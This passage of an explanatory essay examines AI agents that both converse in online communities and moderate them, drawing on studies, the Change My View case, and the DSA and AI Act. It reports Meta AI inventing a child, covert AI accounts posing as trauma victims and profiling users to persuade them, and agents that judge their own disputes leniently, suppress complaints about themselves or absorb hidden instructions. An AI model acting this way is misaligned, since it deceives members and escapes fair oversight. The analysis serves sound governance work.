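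Participants wanted the bot to follow whole conversations and to remember details such as birthdays, and one wanted it to block messages. A bot that did all three would be close to a full dual-role agent. Kuo and colleagues warn that members may worry about misuse and irreversible mistakes as a bot gains more permissions.

At the end of the study, 30 of the 31 participants wanted to keep using Botender. However, they had designed the bot themselves and received $100 each. The largest server had 429 members but only six participants, and the researchers did not survey the other members who might have encountered the bot.

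### The case against AI members

In April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group asked about New York City schools for a child who was both gifted and disabled. Meta AI replied that it had a child like that too. At the time, the chatbot could answer a question in some groups if nobody else had within an hour. In *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities*, Fiesler (2024) uses the case to argue that online communities are for people.

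People often ask a group instead of a search engine because they want an answer from experience, or sympathy, or both. A chatbot has no such experience but tends to claim some, because language models continue a text the way people usually would, and parents in a support group usually talk about their own children. Fiesler, who has type 1 diabetes and follows groups used by parents of diabetic children, writes that it would be "borderline cruel" for a chatbot to offer those parents empathy based on an invented child.

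An operator can tell an agent not to claim it has a child, but the agent will still have no experience of raising one. How much that matters depends on the question. A brewer who asks how much sugar to add mainly needs the right figure, but one whose bottles have just burst may want to hear from someone who has had the same thing happen. Fiesler accepts that chatbots may be useful in some communities.

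Many Reddit moderators think communities are for people. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) interviewed 15 moderators in the summer of 2023, all from communities that restricted AI-generated content. Ten said such content went against the purpose of their community, which was for people to share what they had made themselves. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, where members practise writing fiction, said that someone who just feeds a prompt to ChatGPT gets no practice. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said that people who only wanted information already had Google and Wikipedia.

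Nine moderators also complained about quality, including invented facts and dull prose. Those complaints were about 2023 models and have weakened as models have improved. The objection about purpose is as strong as before, because members get no practice from a story a model writes, even a perfect one.

Better writing can make matters worse. Hawk (2026), in *Are We All Going Bots**t Crazy?*, writes from the forum-software company Discourse that before readers consider what a participant has said, they now have to work out whether it can think. Polished replies can also draw attention away from more accurate ones by people who write less well. Hawk suggests that even a correct reply can leave someone feeling less connected to the community.

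These objections apply much less to an AI that only enforces rules than to one that talks. Reddit's moderators have used AutoModerator for years. A community could reject an AI's stories and opinions and still want it to remove spam. That would leave conversation to people, as the "bad cop" arrangement does.

### What concealment did on Change My View

On the subreddit Change My View, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Lloyd and colleagues interviewed two of its moderators in 2023 and recorded both as having low concern about AI content. One said that AI would make trolling easier but that the moderators would cope.

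Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there without telling members, moderators or Reddit. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the accounts' persuasive tactics, 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments. They tailored their arguments to each user's gender, age, ethnicity and politics, which they inferred from the user's earlier posts. Logan MacGregor, a volunteer moderator of the subreddit, told the podcast Community Signal that there were about 31 accounts, 13 of which got past Reddit's filters, and 1,700 comments. The accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

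The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them. The moderators complained to the university and asked for an apology and a promise not to publish. MacGregor says the researchers and the ethics commission initially refused to stop publication. After the moderators told the community and the press covered the story, the researchers apologised and dropped their plans to publish. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

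MacGregor described the members' reaction as "collective outrage" at the violation of a "decidedly human space". Members also asked about accounts missing from the moderators' list, and how anyone could know that the researchers were real. MacGregor regretted that people now distrusted researchers, who might be the best equipped to help communities deal with AI. Before becoming a moderator, MacGregor had recognised one of the accounts as a bot and suspected that a foreign government was behind it, but did not report it and later felt guilty.

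The moderators received both thanks and abuse. Some members challenged their decision to protect the researchers' identities, and MacGregor defended it after removing a death threat. MacGregor also enjoyed members asking the moderators about their decisions, which rarely happens when moderators just remove comments.

This is one moderator's account, and nobody measured trust before and after the experiment. The researchers had also hidden the AI, invented traumatic histories, profiled users and experimented on them without consent, so the outrage doesn't show how members would treat an openly labelled AI. Those accounts had no power over anyone, but if members discovered that one of their moderators was secretly an AI, they would have reason to doubt its past removals as well as its conversations. That is a good reason for an operator to label a dual-role agent from the start, whether or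 not the law requires it.

### The case for a labelled bot

Goldberg and colleagues support giving AI a social role in communities if members know it is a bot. They propose conversational bots that remind members of the rules, calm arguments and help discussions along. These tasks wear volunteers out, and a few volunteers cannot do them in every thread. They also cite research in which users complied better with the rules after receiving automated explanations of why their posts were removed. They would have people handle relationship conflicts and crises such as suicide threats. The paper presents experts' arguments for such a bot but does not test one.

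Labeling a bot removes the deception, but the bot still has no experience of raising a child. It may not need personal experience to welcome newcomers or remind people of a rule. In the Botender study, one group designed a bot for an indie band's fan server. They had it greet new fans in a sassy, morose way to suit the band's sad country songs, and one participant called the result "unbelievable". Twitch viewers also grew fond of BabyBot, which they knew was a bot.

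A machine may find it easier than a human moderator to calm people down. One Mastodon operator said that users sometimes become defensive when a moderator asks what they meant, and thought the same question from "the computer" might feel less personal. Some bystanders valued Civilbot's detachment for a similar reason. A dual-role agent could lose this advantage as members got to know it, because a question may feel personal when it comes from an account that argued with them yesterday.

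### Where words and behaviour differ

The rules people say they want do not always have the effects they expect. The moderators in Lloyd and colleagues' study believed that restricting AI content protected quality. But the paper cites research which found that a ban on generative AI at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers.

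The moderators may still be right about their own communities. Research that Lloyd and colleagues cite found that activity fell on Stack Exchange after ChatGPT's launch but not in similar Reddit communities, perhaps because people also go to Reddit to socialise. A ban may do more harm on a site that exists to produce answers than on one where people come for each other's company.

Preferences can also be weaker than they sound. Some participants in the experiment on reporting forms asked for a human reviewer, but naming the reviewer barely changed the ratings. Most administrators of large WhatsApp groups were strongly interested in a weekly AI summary of rule-breaking, but few planned to use it actively.

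Members' behaviour can also be misleading about what they want. Members of Change My View argued with the Zurich AI accounts for months, but they thought they were talking to people, so their replies do not show that they were content to talk to an AI.

The interview studies are more useful for learning people's reasons than for estimating how many people hold them. If half of a random sample of 20 administrators wanted a "bad cop", the share among all administrators could still plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The real samples were not random. The WhatsApp administrators were all aged 20 to 40 and had attended college or were still enrolled. Lloyd and colleagues deliberately recruited moderators who restricted AI. They also searched the rules of a large collection of subreddits in 2023 and found that only 4% had a rule about AI, although among the largest 1% of subreddits, 20% did.

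Most of the people in these studies ran or moderated a community. They know how much work an AI might save them, but they are less likely than ordinary members to receive its warnings. The researchers also did not ask directly about an agent that both chats with members and punishes them. Someone who likes one bot that greets newcomers and another that removes spam might object to a single account doing both, or might find a warning easier to accept from a bot they already knew.

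## Ways to divide or combine the two roles

An operator can have an agent chat and enforce rules from one account, or divide these jobs between two accounts or between the agent and people. The table lists six arrangements, and an operator can combine several of them.

| Arrangement | How it works | Conflict it removes |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both roles | One account chats, warns members, removes posts and bans people | None |
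| Two named agents | One account chats and another enforces | Members mistaking the chatting account's opinions for warnings |
| Marked messages | One account does both, with a fixed label on everything it posts as an enforcer | The same confusion, if members notice the label |
| Recusal | People handle all reports from threads where the agent has posted | The agent ruling on replies to its own posts |
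| Warning or flagging only | The agent can object to a post or refer it to people, but cannot remove it or ban anyone | Members fearing that the agent will ban them for arguing |
| Human review of bans | The agent proposes each ban and a person decides | The agent expelling an opponent by itself |

### One account or two

A single agent with both roles is the cheapest to run. On the brewing forum, the account that gave the sugar figure could correct it, thank the critic and deal with the insult within seconds. But the operator has to trust the agent to be fair about its own posts, even though a model's rulings can change depending on who is talking to it and whose name is on a text. Clawd Clawderberg held both roles on Moltbook, but the case offers little guidance without a log of its decisions.

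The forum might have two named agents: a Brewing Helper that answers questions and argues, and a Forum Moderator that only enforces rules. Members would know that nothing the Helper writes is an official warning. BabyBot and Nightbot were a similar pair on Twitch. The Moderator could also play the "bad cop" that some WhatsApp administrators wanted, leaving the Helper on good terms with everyone.

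However, the Moderator then has no history of helping members to draw on when it makes an unpopular decision. Members may also ask the Helper why a post disappeared, since it is the account that talks to them. The operator then has to give the Helper access to the Moderator's reasons or have it refer members elsewhere. If the Helper defends removals, members will soon see it as an enforcer again.

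### How separate two accounts can be

Kuo and colleagues use "bot" for the application that members see and "AI agent" for the software behind it, and they point out that one bot may run on several agents. An operator can also run two bots on one agent, so giving the bots different names doesn't guarantee that they judge independently.

The benefit of a second account depends on what it shares with the first. If the two share a conversation history, the Moderator will see the disputed answer as its own earlier work, which models tend to judge leniently. The operator can easily avoid this by giving the Moderator a new session and hiding the account names. Separate memories also offer some protection against hidden instructions. A member who has spent weeks planting fragments of instructions in the Helper's memory would have to start again with the Moderator, although the Moderator could still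 encounter instructions hidden in the thread it has to read.

Two accounts that run on the same model will probably share its mistakes, such as confusing gallons with litres. Another company's model might catch the error, but it could still share the general bias of models toward model-written text.

No choice of model changes the operator's interests. If a sugar manufacturer runs the forum, both accounts work for the manufacturer. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, offers a useful standard for independence. It requires a body that settles disputes between users and platforms to be impartial and financially independent of both sides, and its members' pay must not depend on the outcome (text published by the Council of the European Union, 2022). Two accounts with one operator would not meet that standard, so calling the second one an independent reviewer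 would mislead members.

Operators can measure how much independence they have gained by collecting old disputes in which the Helper was wrong, having the Moderator rule on them, and counting how many of the errors it misses. If it misses nearly all of them, its judgment is hardly independent of the Helper's, even though the two post from separate accounts.

### Labelling official messages

An operator can also keep one account for both roles and label its official messages, for example with "Moderator notice" and the number of the rule. Twitch's moderators, by contrast, had a badge they could not turn off, so it also appeared on their casual messages. The forum's software should add the label whenever the agent uses an enforcement tool, because the model might omit it or a member might persuade the model to misuse it.

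Labelling official messages takes little effort, and it requires the agent to decide whether an ambiguous remark such as "Please keep this civil" is an official notice or a member's opinion. But a label doesn't change the account's powers. A nervous member who reads an unlabelled "I stand by that figure" still knows that the same account could issue a ban a minute later.

There is little evidence on whether such labels would change how members react. Naming the reviewer made little difference in the experiment with reporting forms, but a member in the middle of an argument might take more notice.

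### Recusal in numbers

Software can enforce a simple form of recusal by blocking the agent from acting on reports from any thread where it has posted. Judging by Moltbook, a hard limit like this should be more reliable than advising the agent to be fair.

This arrangement takes up people's time. Suppose the brewing forum receives 1,000 reports a month and the agent has posted in 30% of the threads. If reports are spread evenly across threads, 300 go to people. At three minutes each, that is 15 hours of work a month.

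Reports may not be spread evenly across threads, because an agent that argues is likely to attract rude replies. If the threads it has posted in draw reports at twice the usual rate, then 30 of them would produce as many reports as 60 ordinary threads. With 30 such threads in every 100, they would account for 60 / (60 + 70), or about 46%, of all reports, so people would receive about 462 reports and need 23 hours to handle them. If the agent has posted in a share *p* of threads and these draw reports at *r* times the usual rate, the share of reports that go to people is *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*).

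| Threads where the agent has posted | Reports to people, even rate | Reports to people, double rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 (5 hours) | 182 (9 hours) |
| 30% | 300 (15 hours) | 462 (23 hours) |
| 60% | 600 (30 hours) | 750 (37.5 hours) |

Without the agent, people would need 50 hours to handle all 1,000 reports, so the agent saves them time in every row. But the table is based on a fixed total of 1,000. If the forum received 1,000 reports before the agent arrived, and the agent's posts then doubled the rate of reports in 30% of threads, the new total would be 1,300. People would receive 600 of these and need 30 hours.

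Three minutes may also be too short for these reports, since somebody has to read the argument and check how much sugar is safe. At ten minutes each, 462 reports would take 77 hours, which is more work than the volunteers did before they had an agent.

The easiest way to reduce the burden is for the agent to post less. Models in the facilitation study were much more likely than human experts to join a discussion, so the operator may have to limit how often the agent posts. Kuo and colleagues describe Koala, a Slack chatbot that lets a group set its proactivity to high, medium or low.

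The operator could also narrow the rule to require recusal only when the reported post is a direct reply to the agent. If a fifth of the 462 reports concerned such replies, people would have to review about 92, which would take them under five hours. But the rule would not cover a critic's post if it warned the questioner directly or started a new thread about the agent's bad advice. A broader rule modelled on Wikipedia's, which also counts past disputes with the same person, could disqualify an agent that talks to everyone from most of its cases.

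Members could exploit any of these rules. Someone planning to post abuse at night could first ask the agent a question, so that answering would disqualify the agent from moderating them until a volunteer woke up. Wikipedia avoids a similar trick by not counting purely administrative contact as involvement, but that exception would not cover answering a question about beer. A forum could let the agent act on obvious spam and hide other posts until a person is available. Hiding posts would still be risky in the bottle dispute, because the questioner might bottle the beer while the warning was hidden.

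Whether recusal works also depends on the reviewers who take over. An agent that cites rules may sway them, as businesses swayed participants in the Dianping experiment. The forum could reduce this influence by sending reviewers the thread without further argument from the agent and asking them to check the sugar figure before they judge the insult.

### Limiting what the agent can do

An agent that can only warn or flag may still argue with members, but it cannot punish them for answering back. This arrangement also gives people a chance to catch its mistakes, as reviewers did in the Polish counterspeech experiment.

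An agent that only flags posts, leaving people to decide on removals, would still influence enforcement. If it also sorts members' reports and people see only those it passes on, it can protect one of its own answers by withholding complaints about that answer. Reports about the agent should therefore go straight to people under every arrangement. Members may also still fear arguing with the agent if its flags nearly always lead to removals. An agent that issues public warnings is still doing some of the enforcement.

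The main drawback is that people have to make every removal, which could take up to 50 hours a month on the brewing forum, or less if the agent gathers the relevant posts and rules for them. The limits on the agent may also loosen over time. Rules Hub already offers automatic removal as an option, and Horne reports that Reddit expects the tool to eventually take over many of AutoModerator's enforcement jobs.

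Reviewing bans would take people much less work than reviewing removals, because bans are rarer. The log of Reddit moderators' actions from the study of throwaway accounts had about one ban for every 14 removals. If the brewing agent removed 500 posts a month and proposed bans at that rate, people would have about 36 bans to review. Even at 15 minutes each, this would take about nine hours a month.

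On Twitch, fast bans seemed to deter spam, so waiting for a person to review each ban could weaken enforcement. The agent could mute the account for a few hours during the review. But reviewing bans doesn't help the critic in the bottle dispute if the agent deletes the safety warning without proposing a ban.

A reviewer who simply approves whatever the agent proposes would also add little. Under EU rules, publishers need not label AI-written text on public affairs if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines this review as examining the substance with relevant knowledge and judgement, and excludes superficial or purely formal checks. The definition has no legal bearing on bans, but a forum could borrow it, which would require reviewers to at least read the thread.

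### What the Digital Services Act requires

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, a company must give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or demotes the user's post, or suspends their account, for breaking the law or the company's terms. The statement must cover the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. The duty does not apply to deceptive bulk advertising, or if the company has no contact details for the user. Warnings are not among the restrictions that require a statement.

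Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain free of charge. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". An agent may therefore impose a ban by itself, but it may not decide the complaint alone. Staff must supervise complaint decisions but don't have to make each one, so an operator who gives people the final decision on every ban does more than the DSA requires. Users can also take a dispute to an outside body under Article 21, although its decisions don't bind the platform.

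The DSA has no rule against an agent judging replies to its own posts. Article 14 requires companies to enforce their terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", and a member could argue that an agent which rules on insults to itself is not objective. It is uncertain whether a court would agree. A statement of reasons must disclose that a program took part in the decision, but it need not disclose whether the same program had been arguing with the post's author.

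The DSA exempts micro and small enterprises from its duties on complaints and outside dispute bodies, unless regulators have designated their service as a very large platform. It still requires them to give reasons for their decisions. A small company that ran its own brewing forum would have to explain why its agent removed a post, but would not have to have staff supervise appeals. It is less clear how these rules apply to a hobbyist who hosts a forum for free.

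The DSA's moderation duties fall on the company that provides the service, so they mostly don't apply to volunteer moderators on a large platform. If an independent team bans somebody from its subreddit under its own rules, the decision probably falls outside these duties. If the volunteers are only carrying out the company's instructions, their decisions may count as the company's. The company remains responsible for reports of illegal content that arrive through its official channel, whoever looks at them first.

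A volunteer's agent could therefore ban a member from a subreddit without the DSA requiring a reason, while Reddit would have to give one if it suspended the member's whole account. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), the Commission designated Reddit as a very large platform on 31 August 2026, and Reddit must meet the extra obligations by January 2027. The designation applies to the company and does not make independent volunteers its staff.

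### The duty to disclose an AI

The EU's AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that recent amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases to 2 December 2027, but left this duty in place. Providers of older systems had extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to the text and images their systems generate. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

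Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), AI bots on social networks and agents that can exchange messages with people must disclose that they are AI, but spam filters and rule-based replies are not covered. If the two roles had separate accounts, the Helper would have to make this disclosure. The Moderator might not have to if it only removed posts, but it probably would if it also answered members' questions about them.

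An agent must clearly disclose that it is an AI no later than the first interaction, and a vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough. The European Commission expects a single prominent notice to suffice in most cases, with reminders in riskier ones such as complaints handling. The agent must also identify itself as an AI when asked what it is, and disclose on whose behalf it acts. Knowing whom the agent acts for would help members who are unsure whether to complain to the platform or to the volunteer who set it up.

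None of these disclosures includes the agent's power to ban. The guidelines come closest in recommending that voice systems give reminders in longer conversations, particularly when the AI's role changes, but the reminder is only that the speaker is an AI. An operator who wants members to know that a friendly account can also expel them would have to add that disclosure.

The disclosure duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and releases it or puts it into service under their own name. A volunteer who switches on a company's ready-made agent would not usually be the provider, but one who builds an agent and launches it under their own name might be. The exemption for personal, non-professional activity covers only people who use a system, so it would not exempt a volunteer who counts as a provider. The duty also applies to open-source systems.

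"Obvious" AIs are exempt, but the European Commission interprets this narrowly and does not regard chatbots on online platforms as obvious. A separate exemption covers systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. This might include an experiment like the one on Change My View, although ethical standards and data-protection law would still apply.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. National regulators do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission, its AI Office enforces the Act when one company provides both the model and the system built on it, or when the AI is part of a very large platform. The AI Office could therefore oversee Reddit's own AI features, while a national regulator would usually oversee an agent on a small independent forum.

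### Reddit's bot labels

Reddit has its own disclosure rule. According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced an "[App]" label for permitted automated accounts on 25 March 2026, in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Huffman explained that anyone who sees the label is dealing with "a machine, not a person", according to Social Media Today. Reddit already labelled what apps posted, and it planned to label account profiles from 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

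The label covers more programs than the AI Act does because it includes scripted bots. SQ Magazine lists moderator bots, news bots and utility bots among the accounts that receive the label, so a member can see that an account is automated but not whether it can remove posts.

The label "[App]" alone may also not satisfy the AI Act. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?* (2026) warns companies that a vague label such as "agent" will not be enough, and "app" is arguably vaguer. A dual-role agent on Reddit should describe itself more fully, for example as "an AI that answers questions and can remove posts in this community, run by its moderators".

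### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's recommendations

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, wants people to have a larger role in moderation than the DSA requires. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) lists the group's eight recommendations for companies and policymakers. The first is that automation should help human moderators, not replace them, for instance by flagging posts while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. The EFF also wants users to be able to add context when they appeal, and human moderators to decide the appeals promptly.

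The flagging-only arrangement fits these recommendations best. Human review of bans partly satisfies them, since the agent would still remove posts by itself. Having one agent chat and another enforce, with no human involved, would not satisfy them, however carefully the operator separated the accounts.

The EFF bases its case on the errors of large automated systems. It cites leaked documents in which Meta's programs for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. Those programs predate today's language models and did not talk with anyone, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a dual-role agent would be wrong. The argument for human appeals would still apply to a more accurate agent, because the agent would be personally involved in some of the cases it decides.

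Four of the other recommendations are also for companies, which should disclose when and how they use automation, audit their systems for bias, assess the effects of their moderation on human rights, and hold outside suppliers to the same principles. The last two are for lawmakers, who should avoid requiring automated moderation or dictating platforms' technical choices to favour or disfavour particular speech. The EFF's caution about technical mandates suggests it might prefer operators to adopt arrangements such as separate accounts voluntarily.

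The audits would need an extra test for a dual-role agent. The EFF asks companies to pay particular attention to less-resourced languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones. An agent could treat all these groups equally and still be harsher on people who had argued with it. To detect that, an auditor would have to compare its decisions, including decisions to leave posts up, on similar posts by people who had argued with it and people who had not.
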